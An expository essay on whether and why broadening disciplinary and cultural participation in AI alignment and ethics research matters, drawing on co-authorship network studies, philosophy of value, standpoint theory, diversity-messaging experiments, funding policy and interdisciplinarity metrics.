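# The value of interdisciplinary and culturally diverse participation in AI alignment and ethics research

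## Who does AI alignment and ethics research, and what broadening it means

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Most of it belongs to the larger AI safety research community, which studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. AI ethics is research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems, and on whose values they serve. All of this research depends partly on judgments about what people want and what counts as harm, so many people argue that it should draw on more disciplines than computer science, and on more cultural traditions than those of the few countries where companies build most AI systems. Here, "broadening" means bringing in people from those other disciplines and traditions. Some advocates value broadening for itself, and others because they expect it to improve the research.

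AI safety and AI ethics both took formal shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). AI safety began with alignment, and its founding ideas came from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk, the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Its early technical problems included reward hacking, where a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics grew out of applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for a social arrangement that the system has copied and amplified.

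Researchers draw the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics differently, so any count of people in each field depends on the definitions used. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines a simple definition on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. A study of racial bias in hiring software would then count as AI safety, and the paper argues that the definition conflicts with how many people in the field talk. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) also defines safety broadly, as the whole technical and organizational effort to prevent harm from AI, and treats alignment as its technical core. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that concern for the far future is itself a position in moral philosophy, so it is odd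 to call only the other side "ethics". It treats the picture of two opposed camps as a caricature, since the camps overlap, disagree internally and leave many views out.

### Kinds of diversity

Researchers differ in several ways, and studies of diversity do not all measure the same one. Demographic diversity means differences within a group in gender, age, ethnicity or nationality. Cognitive diversity means differences in knowledge, values or ways of solving problems. A group can have one without the other. A woman from Lagos and a man from Oslo who took the same doctorate in machine learning may approach a problem in much the same way, while twin sisters may approach it differently if one is a lawyer and the other a statistician. Because ways of thinking are hard to observe, some studies use education as a convenient but rough measure of cognitive diversity.

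A cultural tradition is a shared body of values, concepts and practices, such as a religious, national or Indigenous one. Studies often use ethnicity or nationality as a stand-in for it, because a paper's byline gives the author's name and institution but not their moral outlook. But team members from five different countries may well share a single tradition of thinking about, say, what children owe their parents.

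*The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, calls research multidisciplinary when each discipline adds a separate contribution, and interdisciplinary when researchers blend or juxtapose concepts from several disciplines. Transdisciplinary research goes further and integrates the disciplines' theories and methods. A study of chatbots is multidisciplinary if a lawyer writes its chapter on liability. It becomes interdisciplinary if the engineers also redesign their test because the lawyer has explained what negligence is. The report adds that researchers use these terms inconsistently, so the term a paper uses for itself is weak evidence of which kind of research it is.

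### Three levels of broadening

Broadening can happen within one team, when a philosopher and a machine learning engineer design a study together. It can happen across a field, when different kinds of teams publish on the same problem and read and criticize each other's work. It can also involve people who supply judgments or data but are not researchers, such as raters whose comparisons of a chatbot's answers are used to train it.

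A field can be diverse even if every team in it is uniform. For instance, economists might write only with economists and anthropologists only with anthropologists, while both groups study how AI systems should treat their users. A company can also collect ratings from sixty countries while a handful of engineers in one city write the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Evidence about diversity within teams, across a field or among raters therefore does not automatically apply to the other two. For example, people in an experiment on mixed teams must agree on a plan and understand each other's terms, but separate teams in a field need not do either, and a rater may never meet a researcher.

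It is not always clear who belongs to a research team. The National Academies committee counts anyone who works toward the team's shared goal, including people from the community under study, and says such members help to define the problem as well as solve it. A useful test of membership is whether someone, whatever their training, helps to choose the question rather than only providing data by answering it.

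### Who takes part now

Several recent studies describe who does this research and who they work with. None compares similar projects by broader and narrower groups, so the studies cannot show what broadening participation would achieve.

The most detailed map of the two fields comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They gathered 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at four general AI conferences, five on language processing and three on ethics or safety. They kept papers that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones based on their titles and abstracts. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as purely safety (44.6%), those that matched only ethics keywords as purely ethics (45.9%),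 and the rest as mixed (9.5%).

Roytburg and Miller then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 researchers who had at least two papers in the collection, linking any two who had written a paper together. Their main result was that 83.1% of links stayed within one group, a measure of homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself. They interpret this to mean that over four in five collaborations join people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

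That reading is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's own count, in which 51.0% of the authors in the network are mixed. The 83.1% can be reproduced from the figures for the separate fields by assuming that every author belongs to either safety or ethics. Of the links that involve safety authors, 73.5% stay within safety, and the figure for ethics is 68.2%. So for every 100 links within safety, about 36 more run from safety to another group. If all 36 run to ethics, the ethics figure implies about 77 links within ethics. Then 177 of 213 links stay within a field, which is 83.1%, the published number. The same method reproduces the figures for the network without its 100, 200 or 300 best-connected authors. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem either to have left out the mixed authors or to have assigned each one to a field. Either way, 83.1% is not the share of all collaborations that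 take place between specialists.

Still, the separation between safety and ethics research is real. If the purely safety and purely ethics authors in the network chose co-authors at random from both groups, about 51% of their links would stay within a field, far below the observed 83.1%.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how closely safety and ethics authors are connected through chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are shuffled at random over the same network. The figure is 23.6% for safety-safety pairs but only 15.0% for ethics-ethics pairs, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety author than of another randomly chosen ethics author. The measure therefore partly reflects the denser network among safety researchers, which makes the shortfall weaker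 evidence of a divide between the fields. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average within-field pair is no longer statistically significant.

Roytburg and Miller also claim that a few people hold the two fields together. The top 1% of authors by number of links, some 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, the same authors still lie on 52.9% of the paths, because prolific co-authors sit between any two groups in this network and in most others. The actual division into safety and ethics adds about five percentage points. When the links are instead rewired at random, with each author keeping the same number of them, the figure is 38.3%. The network as a whole therefore has unusually central hubs, but this is a feature of co-authorship in AI research and little evidence about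 the border between the two fields.

The claim that these connections are fragile fares worse. Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors step by step and report that connectivity collapses much faster than in the random comparisons. Their figures for the top 5% of authors do not bear this out:

| Best-connected authors removed | Share of safety-ethics paths through the top 5%: actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
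|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The share falls by about 37 points in the actual network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. A falling share may not indicate fragility anyway, since it may only mean that the paths now run through other people. The abstract also mistakenly attributes more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers, while the table gives that figure for 5% of authors. The same wording appears in the version that Roytburg and Miller published in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference.

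All of these numbers depend on keywords. The safety list includes "explainability", "honesty" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency", "misinformation" and "hate speech". A fairness paper that mentions validation could therefore count as mixed, while a paper that addresses the concerns of both fields in the vocabulary of one would count as belonging only to that field. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords wrongly flagged 41.3% of the papers outside safety as safety and 56% of those outside ethics as ethics. Roytburg and Miller therefore added the language model, which agreed closely with two human annotators about which papers belonged in the collection, but they still divided the papers into safety, ethics and mixed by counting keywords.

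*Whose Safety?* (2026) shows how much this matters. It covers the same six years and nearly the same number of papers, 6,408, but classes 4,226 as ethics and 2,182 as safety, about two to one, where Roytburg and Miller found the fields almost equal. Of the safety papers, 97.1% appeared at machine learning and language processing conferences, and the three ethics venues published only 63 of them. Automated metrics appear in 93.8% of safety papers and 68.5% of ethics papers, and only about 1% of safety papers study people. Methods don't establish a researcher's discipline, since a psychologist may run a benchmark, but if psychologists and sociologists had a large part in conference research on AI safety, we would expect to see their usual kinds of evidence more often.

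Co-authorship also measures only the first of the three levels, the team. A safety researcher who reads fairness papers every week but never co-writes with fairness researchers counts as fully separate from them, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their network does not capture this kind of influence. They leave out preprints, journals and company reports as well. That is a serious gap for AI safety in particular, because its researchers have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes.

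In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors examined four places where members of that ecosystem meet and produce knowledge: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. These communities came together around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future has great moral weight) and the study of existential risk.

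Ahmed and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing process. Their example is a computer science student who wants to act ethically, joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* there and finds the forums. The student later takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Recruitment and research thus happen through the same channels. Funding widened these channels, especially in 2022, when a fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave grants to many of the community's organizations and projects. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt, but by then the community's members had spread through companies, universities and policy organizations.

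This account shows how people enter the field, which a count of papers cannot, and helps explain why newcomers would tend to share the outlook of those already there. It is limited as evidence of narrowness because Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth and left AI ethics aside. Their study therefore cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics, or than any other young field with its own forums and funders. They also wrote for a critical audience, since the article appeared in a special journal issue on the power of the AI industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Critics of AI safety often say that so homogeneous a community has blind spots, but *Studying People to Study AI* reports that the field has since widened to include work on governance and on the safety of whole systems.

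*Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (David Gray Widder, 2024) draws on 75 interviews with technologists, including developers, artists and activists, to examine whose AI ethics work others accept as legitimate. Work that moved toward scholarly authority, automation and quantification had gained some acceptance, but work based on lived experience had not. If this pattern is general, a project can recruit people from outside the usual disciplines, and so look broad by headcount, but still discard the knowledge it recruited them for.

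Most of the available figures on researchers' nationality, ethnicity and gender describe AI research as a whole. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites sources from 2021 to 2024 for its statement that White and Asian, English-speaking men dominate AI research. It adds that people in a handful of countries conceive and develop most AI technology. The same may be true of alignment and ethics research. But only about 6% of the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected were about safety or ethics, and a group that small could have a quite different make-up without noticeably changing the overall figures.

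## Whether diversity of researchers is valued for itself or for its results

Whether it matters that AI alignment and ethics research is narrow depends on why anyone would want it to be broader. Philosophers distinguish intrinsic value, which a thing has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has because of what it brings about. A vaccine has instrumental value because it prevents disease, while happiness is a common example of something with intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the difference through a series of questions about why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it satisfies their needs, which may be good because it brings them pleasure. The series must eventually end with something whose goodness does not come from anything else.

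Advocates of broader participation in AI research support it for different reasons. One might say that mixed teams make fewer mistakes and that mistakes in AI systems hurt people. Another might say that it is unfair to shut people out of a career because of where they were born. The two could support the same hiring policy for years without noticing that they disagree. But if mixed teams turned out to make just as many mistakes as uniform ones, only the second advocate's reason would still hold.

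Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues that philosophers often treat two distinctions as one. The first is between what people value for its own sake and what they value for the sake of something else. The second is between value a thing has because of its internal properties and value it has because of its relations to other things. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which someone may value for its own sake, but only because of the role such pans play in our lives.

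The value of diversity in a team can also depend on circumstances outside the team. People care whether a research team includes women because of a history that lies outside the team, while nobody minds whether it includes people born in both odd and even years. So a person can value a mixed team as an end and still accept that its value depends on circumstances. Pointing to those circumstances does not show that diversity is only a means. Here "intrinsic value" has its traditional meaning of value for its own sake, wherever that value comes from.

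### A test case

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something has intrinsic value by imagining it existing entirely by itself and asking whether its existence would still be good. A version of this test separates the positions on broadening participation. Suppose that a narrow team and a broad team would publish exactly the same research, with the same effects. If the narrow team did the work, would anything of value be missing?

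If a narrow team produced results as good as a diverse team's, someone who values diversity only for its results would have to say that nothing was missing. Many people would disagree, and a second case can show what they think is missing. Suppose a laboratory drew lots among equally good applicants from all over the world and happened to pick five engineers from the same city. If nothing seems to be missing now, the original complaint was about exclusion, and the lack of diversity was only a sign of it. Someone who still feels a loss values diversity for itself.

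That last position is rarer than talk of "valuing diversity" suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, one of the most comprehensive proposed. It includes knowledge, cooperation, freedom and the just distribution of goods, but not diversity. Most arguments for broadening participation that don't appeal to better research appeal to fairness or respect.

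### How diversity could improve research

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) sets out the instrumental argument in detail. It criticizes how developers usually handle disagreement, for instance by keeping only the majority label when several people label the same post as hateful or harmless. This removes minority judgments from the data, including those of people who may know the most about the matter.

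One argument for diversity is that researchers with different social or disciplinary backgrounds tend to bring different knowledge, skills and ways of representing a problem. Together they consider more aspects of a problem and are less likely to make the same mistakes. For example, when people rate a medical chatbot's answers, a pharmacist may notice a dangerous dose, while a linguist may notice a sentence that patients will misread.

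But this knowledge helps only if the members tell each other what they know. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on findings from psychology and organizational science that people in socially uniform groups tend to assume the others know and think what they do, so they leave things unsaid. They also keep doubts to themselves to fit in, even when the group only appears to agree. People in mixed groups expect disagreement, prepare for it and explain themselves more fully. This second mechanism could work even if the members thought alike, because expecting disagreement is enough to change their behaviour.

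Fazelpour and Fleisher expect diversity to help most when work is complex or uncertain, or needs knowledge that comes from a particular situation, and to help little in routine work. Mixed groups also experience friction and misunderstanding, and they need a culture in which people feel free to speak. The argument therefore gives a reason to broaden participation in some alignment work, such as deciding how a chatbot should advise someone who wants to leave an arranged marriage, but not in other work, such as checking that a training script runs.

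The argument also applies to questions beyond taste and morality. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that medical experts' disagreements about clinical data can be informative. Another of their examples is red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. One evaluator may realize that an innocent-looking output would identify a patient if combined with another dataset. If the evaluators work separately and the majority decides, her discovery looks like an outlier. Adding more kinds of evaluators would not help much, because nobody would hear her reasons.

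Open disagreement has benefits of its own, because people who reject a claim are expected to say why, and each side has a motive to look for evidence and for flaws in the other's case. Social diversity makes such disagreement more likely, but Fazelpour and Fleisher say that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. People with the same background and training can disagree strongly, while a socially diverse team can agree on everything. To that extent, the argument supports encouraging dissent whether or not the team is diverse.

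Fazelpour and Fleisher note that a conclusion can have stronger support when people reach it through different evidence or lines of reasoning than when they all reason alike. In the test case, the broad team's paper might therefore deserve more trust than the narrow team's identical paper. This benefit is still instrumental, since it serves knowledge, but comparing the two papers would not reveal it. Fazelpour and Fleisher also hold that making hidden assumptions explicit and exposing them to scrutiny is valuable in its own right. However, they value the scrutiny itself, and a mixed team is one way to get it.

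### Objectivity through criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino made the best-known case for this emphasis on scrutiny in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She argued that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and that researchers who all share an assumption have difficulty noticing it. For example, a team might train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings and assume that these show what users want. An economist might accept that assumption, while a psychologist who studies gambling would ask whether people approve of everything they choose.

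Longino concluded that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals, and that a community is objective to the degree that criticism can change what its members believe. This requires recognized places to publish criticism, shared standards for judging it, a real response to it, and equal intellectual authority among qualified critics. Her account supports diversity across a field at least as much as within teams, since the psychologist could publish her objection from another university. It also implies that recruitment alone achieves little. A field that discounts lived experience, as Widder's interviews suggest AI ethics does, may include the right critics and still deny them equal authority.

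### Standpoint theory, and whether position brings insight

Standpoint theorists make a more specific claim about who the right critics are. Fazelpour and Fleisher, who accept the theory, divide it into three parts. The first is that what people can know depends partly on their history and social situation. The second is that a standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people achieve by reflecting together on an oppressive arrangement and resisting it. The third is that people who have achieved a standpoint often know more about the matters it concerns. For example, someone who has spent years organizing against racial abuse online may recognize a coded insult that other readers miss.

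One objection is that a social position does not guarantee insight. Many people in a marginalized group have never thought much about how the group's disadvantages arise, and those who have thought about it disagree. The second part of the theory is meant to answer this objection by treating a standpoint as something people have to achieve, so that some members of the group may lack it and some outsiders may share it. Fazelpour and Fleisher conclude that adding annotators from a demographic group can create false confidence if they lack the relevant expertise. They recommend partnerships with community leaders, advocacy groups and other civil society organizations.

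The answer works, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a member of the group doesn't see what the theory predicts, a defender can always say that she has not achieved the standpoint. Fazelpour and Fleisher mention a more modest alternative, feminist empiricism, which explains much of the same pattern as the result of people in different positions having encountered different evidence. This is easier to test, since researchers can check whether raters with a certain experience find harms that others miss. In either version, the advantage concerns the group's own circumstances and the forces that shape them. This is a reason to include people with such experience in work on hate speech or hiring software, but it gives little reason to expect them to be better at tracing a neural network's internal computations.

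### Arguments that do not depend on better research

Paula Boddington, in notes for a University of Oxford project on codes of ethics for AI research, distinguishes including diverse groups for reasons of fairness from including them in the hope of better results. Perhaps the simplest reason of fairness is fair access to careers. Positions in AI research bring income, standing and influence, and a person who loses one because of prejudice is wronged whether or not the research suffers.

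The argument from fairness supports open recruitment and the removal of barriers. It does not determine what a team should look like, because a fair procedure can produce a lopsided result. It also supports cultural and demographic diversity much better than it supports a mix of disciplines. A laboratory that needs someone to optimize code does not treat an anthropologist unfairly when it rejects her for lack of programming experience. The case for including more disciplines therefore has to rest mostly on results.

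Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes a different wrong, which people suffer as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because they have had too little part in shaping their society's concepts. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before it had a name. Suppose that a company ignores its data workers' reports about a harmful dataset but removes the data for an unrelated reason. The result is the same as if the company had listened, but the workers still have a complaint. However, Fricker's argument implies that researchers must listen properly, and a company could hire a very mixed team without doing so.

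The broadest claim is that people affected by AI systems should have a say in the values those systems follow. People often add that this would make the systems legitimate, and whether the claim is intrinsic or instrumental depends on what "legitimate" means. If rules are legitimate when people accept them, having a say is a means to acceptance, which advertising might achieve just as well. If rules are legitimate when whoever made them had the right to do so, having a say is part of what makes them legitimate. For example, many people would think that a law had authority if a parliament passed it but not if a dictator issued the same law.

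In this second sense, having a say matters as an end, but only when the decision governs people's lives in some way. Residents of Jakarta have a serious claim to a say in what a chatbot used across Indonesia will tell their children about religion, but no comparable claim over a theorem about matrices. The argument therefore applies to the choice of values but not to much of the technical research.

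Even where a group is owed representation, hiring researchers from it is a poor way to provide it. An Indonesian engineer at a company in San Francisco does not represent Indonesia, because Indonesians did not choose her and cannot dismiss her. She may also be unlike most Indonesians, for example if she belongs to a small religious minority or left the country at the age of five. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), distinguished standing for a group by resembling it from acting for it. A researcher's background can at most allow her to stand for a group. Votes, citizens' panels and negotiations with elected bodies come closer to acting for it, and none of them requires the participants to become researchers. The engineer's knowledge may still improve the work, but that is a reason to value diversity for its results.

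Boddington suggests that a project that seeks diversity only for the sake of justice may need different strategies from one that also wants better outcomes. A formal panel could give women a fair share of the seats, yet it may do little for the quality of decisions if its members hardly talk to each other.

### The charge of blind spots

These arguments appear in a long-running dispute about the alignment community. Bristow and colleagues report, without endorsing, the views of critics from AI ethics, who say that alignment researchers are mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds and a few elite institutions. According to these critics, the researchers regard their priorities as impartial, but their shared background leads them to overlook social harms or treat them as less urgent. A sharper version of the criticism is that elites fear human extinction because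 it is the one AI harm that would also affect them.

Defenders reply that arguments should be judged on their merits. Bristow and colleagues record this reply to a related charge, that a corrupt ideology lies behind alignment research. Some researchers inside and outside the community responded that preventing AI catastrophes is worthwhile whatever else the people who developed these ideas may believe.

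The reply is right as a defence of particular conclusions. If someone argues that advanced AI systems will resist being switched off, their schooling has no bearing on whether their premises are true. Critics who conclude that the risk is imaginary because of who worries about it are making a logical error.

The reply is much weaker against the charge of blind spots, because that charge concerns arguments nobody has made. A reader can check every step of an argument and still miss an objection that would have occurred to a labour lawyer. Alignment researchers also rely on estimates that no one can prove, such as how likely a catastrophe is. Agreement on such an estimate is weaker evidence if it comes from a hundred people who went through the same student groups and forums, the route that Ahmed and colleagues describe, than if it comes from a hundred people who reached the estimate separately.

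But this is a reason to look for missing considerations, not evidence that there are any. It also applies to every like-minded group, including critics of alignment. The charge is much stronger when a critic can name a harm or assumption the community missed and explain why a broader group would have caught it.

### How people respond to each rationale

*How university diversity rationales inform student preferences and outcomes* (Starck, Sinclair and Shelton, 2021) reports eight studies in the United States on the effects of the reasons universities give for valuing diversity. In the first four, participants imagined themselves as prospective students and read diversity statements from different universities. An instrumental statement described diversity as a way to enrich students' intellectual experience, while a moral one described it as a matter of justice.

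White participants preferred the instrumental version. When they had to choose which university to attend, 74.6% picked the instrumentally motivated one in the first study and 61.0% in the second. The fourth study compared 179 White and 171 Black participants, who gave each university a rating for how positively they felt about it:

| Participants | Instrumental statement | Moral statement | Control statement |
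|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.59 |
| Black | 3.78 | 3.98 | 3.66 |

The two groups liked the instrumental statement equally, and the gap between them comes almost entirely from how much they liked the moral one. Starck and colleagues acknowledge that their results can be read this way, although they emphasize the instrumental rationale.

Starck and colleagues found the same split outside the online samples. Among families visiting a campus, the 101 White caregivers leaned slightly towards the instrumental university and the 39 Black caregivers leaned towards the moral one. 186 admissions officers expected White and Black applicants to differ in the same way. Yet of the 188 university websites they coded, 56% relied more on instrumental language and 34% relied more on moral language.

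Their last study linked this language to graduation rates, but its evidence is much weaker. At universities that used little moral language, each additional point of instrumental language on a four-point scale was associated with a graduation rate 2.7 percentage points lower for Black students, but the result was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). The published coefficients also imply that, at universities that used little instrumental language, each additional point of moral language was associated with a rate about 3 percentage points lower, and that the highest predicted rates were at universities that used little of either. The study is correlational, and Starck and colleagues doubt that the statements cause the disparities.

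Companies favour instrumental reasons even more strongly. Georgeac and Rattan's *The business case for diversity backfires* (2022) classified Fortune 500 companies' statements on diversity. About 80% made a "business case", that diversity helps performance, and fewer than 5% made a "fairness case", that it is the right thing to do. In five experiments with 151 to 1,019 participants each, people read statements from fictional companies. LGBTQ+ professionals, women looking for jobs in science and engineering, and African American students all expected to feel that they belonged less at a company that made the business case, which made them less interested in joining.

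Georgeac and Rattan explain this by "social identity threat", the worry that colleagues will judge a person's work in light of the group she belongs to. This is a practical problem for the instrumental argument, because a Nigerian researcher hired for her "Nigerian perspective" has reason to wonder whether anyone will listen to her about optimization. The fairness case also caused some threat, but about half as much, according to the American Psychological Association's *Diversity messages may backfire when companies focus on diversity's benefits* (2022). Rattan suggested that it may be best to give no justification for valuing diversity.

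Other groups respond less predictably. The business case seemed to threaten White participants in Georgeac and Rattan's research after the murder of George Floyd, but Starck and colleagues found that White participants preferred instrumental reasons. *Beyond Window Dressing*, a preprint, tested real applications on an online platform for short-term work and found that moral rationales put off more White applicants. Those who applied anyway and whom the researchers hired were less likely to accept some complaints about anti-racist initiatives. The stated reason for valuing diversity can therefore affect who joins as well as how many people do.

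None of these studies involved AI researchers or measured how philosophers or sociologists feel about being invited to join an engineering team. They also cannot show which rationale is correct, since people may dislike a sound argument. Their more limited implication for AI laboratories is that a laboratory that wants broader teams to improve its research may deter some of the people it needs by giving that reason.

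### The reasons public bodies give

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which its member states adopted, lists diversity and inclusiveness among its basic values, alongside human rights, a flourishing environment and peaceful, just societies. This looks like a claim that diversity is valuable in itself. But the document also ties participation to results, such as sharing the benefits of AI more widely. Governments can support it while disagreeing about why diversity matters, which helps to explain its wide support but makes it a poor guide when those reasons would lead to different decisions.

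The US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges funding proposals by their intellectual merit and their broader impacts on society. UC Davis lists the participation of women and underrepresented groups as one of several goals under broader impacts. The NSF thus treats participation as a benefit to society rather than as part of a project's scientific merit. This instrumental argument differs from Fazelpour and Fleisher's.

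On April 18, 2025, NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan issued a new statement of priorities. According to AERA's *National Science Foundation Issues Statement on Priorities, Cancels Chunk of Ongoing Grants* (2025), he wrote that efforts to broaden participation should not favour some groups at the expense of others. Projects whose impact is limited to subgroups defined by protected characteristics no longer fit the agency's priorities. University of Houston's *NSF Past Updates* (2025) records that the NSF then froze new awards and began to terminate existing ones. UC Davis explains that recruitment and outreach must now be open to all Americans.

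The NSF appeals to fairness as well as results, so fairness is not UNESCO's argument alone. In his statement, Panchanathan applies fairness to individuals, who should all have the same opportunities, while advocates of targeted programmes apply it to groups that have faced exclusion. Anyone who defends broadening participation on grounds of fairness therefore has to say which kind they mean.

The instrumental side of the NSF's policy is unsettled too. The National Science Board (2026), which oversees the agency, reported in a briefing that 96% of NSF staff said it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only just over half said the same of broader impacts. About a third said they gave the two criteria equal weight. The board recommended renaming the second criterion "Societal Benefits", which would make its instrumental character even clearer.

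## How to judge whether broadening a team improved its research

When a team is broadened to improve its research, judging whether it worked requires comparing it with a narrower team that has the same problem, the same budget and equally able members. Such pairs rarely exist. If a laboratory adds a philosopher to a group of engineers and the group then publishes a good paper, no one knows what the engineers would have published without her.

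### The missing narrow team

Adding a philosopher to a team of engineers also makes the team larger, which can itself improve the work. Suppose that four engineers check a safety test for flaws, and that each has a 30% chance of noticing any given flaw, independently of the others. Together they will notice about 76% of the flaws. A fifth person with the same independent 30% chance raises this to about 83%, whatever that person studied. A study that compares the team of five with the original four therefore cannot show whether the philosopher's training helped. That requires comparing the team with a philosopher to a team with a fifth engineer. The team with the philosopher may well do better, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the engineers' chances are not really independent.

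The factors a comparison should hold equal depend on the decision. A laboratory with money for one more salary should compare hiring a philosopher with hiring another engineer. A laboratory unsure whether to hire anyone should compare the larger team with the present one, taking into account the added salary and the hours the engineers will spend explaining their work. Ability is harder to hold equal because there is no common scale for measuring it in philosophers and engineers. Researchers can only roughly match people by years of experience or past publications.

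Good teams may also attract varied members. A famous, well-funded laboratory gets applicants from many countries and disciplines, and its papers would probably be good anyway. A survey of laboratories could then find that diversity and quality are correlated even if diversity contributed nothing. The bias can also run the other way. If managers call in other disciplines only after the engineers have failed, mixed teams will look worse because they work on harder problems.

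Randomly assigning people to teams would solve most of this, since fame and money would no longer be correlated with breadth. Randomizing the research itself is harder. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, remark that even under ideal conditions it is difficult to imagine an experiment that randomly makes manuscripts interdisciplinary without changing anything else about them. Most studies therefore adjust for whatever they can measure. For example, Zheng, Li and Wang (2022), in *Expertise diversity of teams predicts originality and long-term impact*, compare teams only with others of the same size, which controls for size but not for fame or ability.

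### Measuring how broad a team is

A study also needs separate measures of the team's make-up and its output. Zheng and colleagues measure make-up as the average distance between every pair of authors, based on the fields in which each had already published. They can do this before the team writes anything. Many other studies use the references in the finished paper instead. The two approaches can give different results, because one well-read economist can cite work from ten fields, and a team whose members come from that many fields can write a paper that draws on only one.

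The usual formula for breadth is the Rao-Stirling index:

Δ = Σ p(i) p(j) d(i,j), summed over all pairs of disciplines with i ≠ j

Here p(i) is the share of the team, or of the references, that belongs to discipline i, and d(i,j) is the distance between disciplines i and j, from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If half the team specializes in computer vision and half in language processing, and the two fields are 0.1 apart, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If half the team are computer scientists and half are theologians, and the two fields are 0.9 apart, the index is 0.45.

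Other cases show how much the formula assumes. Nine computer scientists and one theologian score only 0.16. A team split equally among three disciplines, each at a distance of 0.5 from the others, scores 0.33, which is less than the earlier team of computer scientists and theologians scores with two disciplines, though someone might reasonably call the three-discipline team more diverse. *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity* (2009) acknowledges that the form of any such index prejudges which aspect of diversity is important.

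Researchers often say that the index covers variety (how many disciplines there are), balance (how even their shares are) and disparity (how far apart they are). *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) argues that the formula cannot measure these three things separately because it has only two factors, the shares and the distances. Someone also has to estimate the distances, for instance from how often papers in one field cite papers in another. The National Science Board's *Measuring Cross-Disciplinarity Using Publication Output* (2021) warns that results from publication-based measures are not suitable for comparing countries. It cites work by Wang and Schneider, who examine such measures in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures* (2018).

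A high score doesn't show that research is good, because the formula doesn't measure quality. A student who picked references at random from a university library would score very well. Zheng and colleagues describe two heavily cited AI papers. The team that used a neural network to classify skin cancer was in the top 2% for distance between its members, while the team of computer vision specialists that wrote a paper on image recognition was in the bottom 5%.

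### Measuring the research

Correctness is the most basic criterion, and the best sign of it is that other people repeat the work and get the same result. But a team can be right about something trivial. Correctness is also hard to judge in alignment research. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He coded this very small sample alone, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28%. If independent checks are that rare, a researcher who wants to know whether mixed teams are right more often will usually have to check their results herself.

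The number of errors a team catches is directly relevant to the argument that people with different backgrounds make different errors. But a team that reports twelve corrections may have checked its work unusually carefully, or may have been unusually careless to begin with. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by planting known errors in a dataset and counting how many each team finds, although this tests only for the kinds of error the experimenter could think of.

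Novelty is easier to compute, but it is usually computed from unusual combinations of sources in a paper's references, which makes it almost useless for judging interdisciplinary work. Xiang and colleagues cite a finding by Fontana and colleagues that a widely used novelty measure and a widely used interdisciplinarity measure have a correlation of 0.887, because both rely on pairs of items in the references. A study that finds interdisciplinary papers more novel may therefore have measured the same thing twice.

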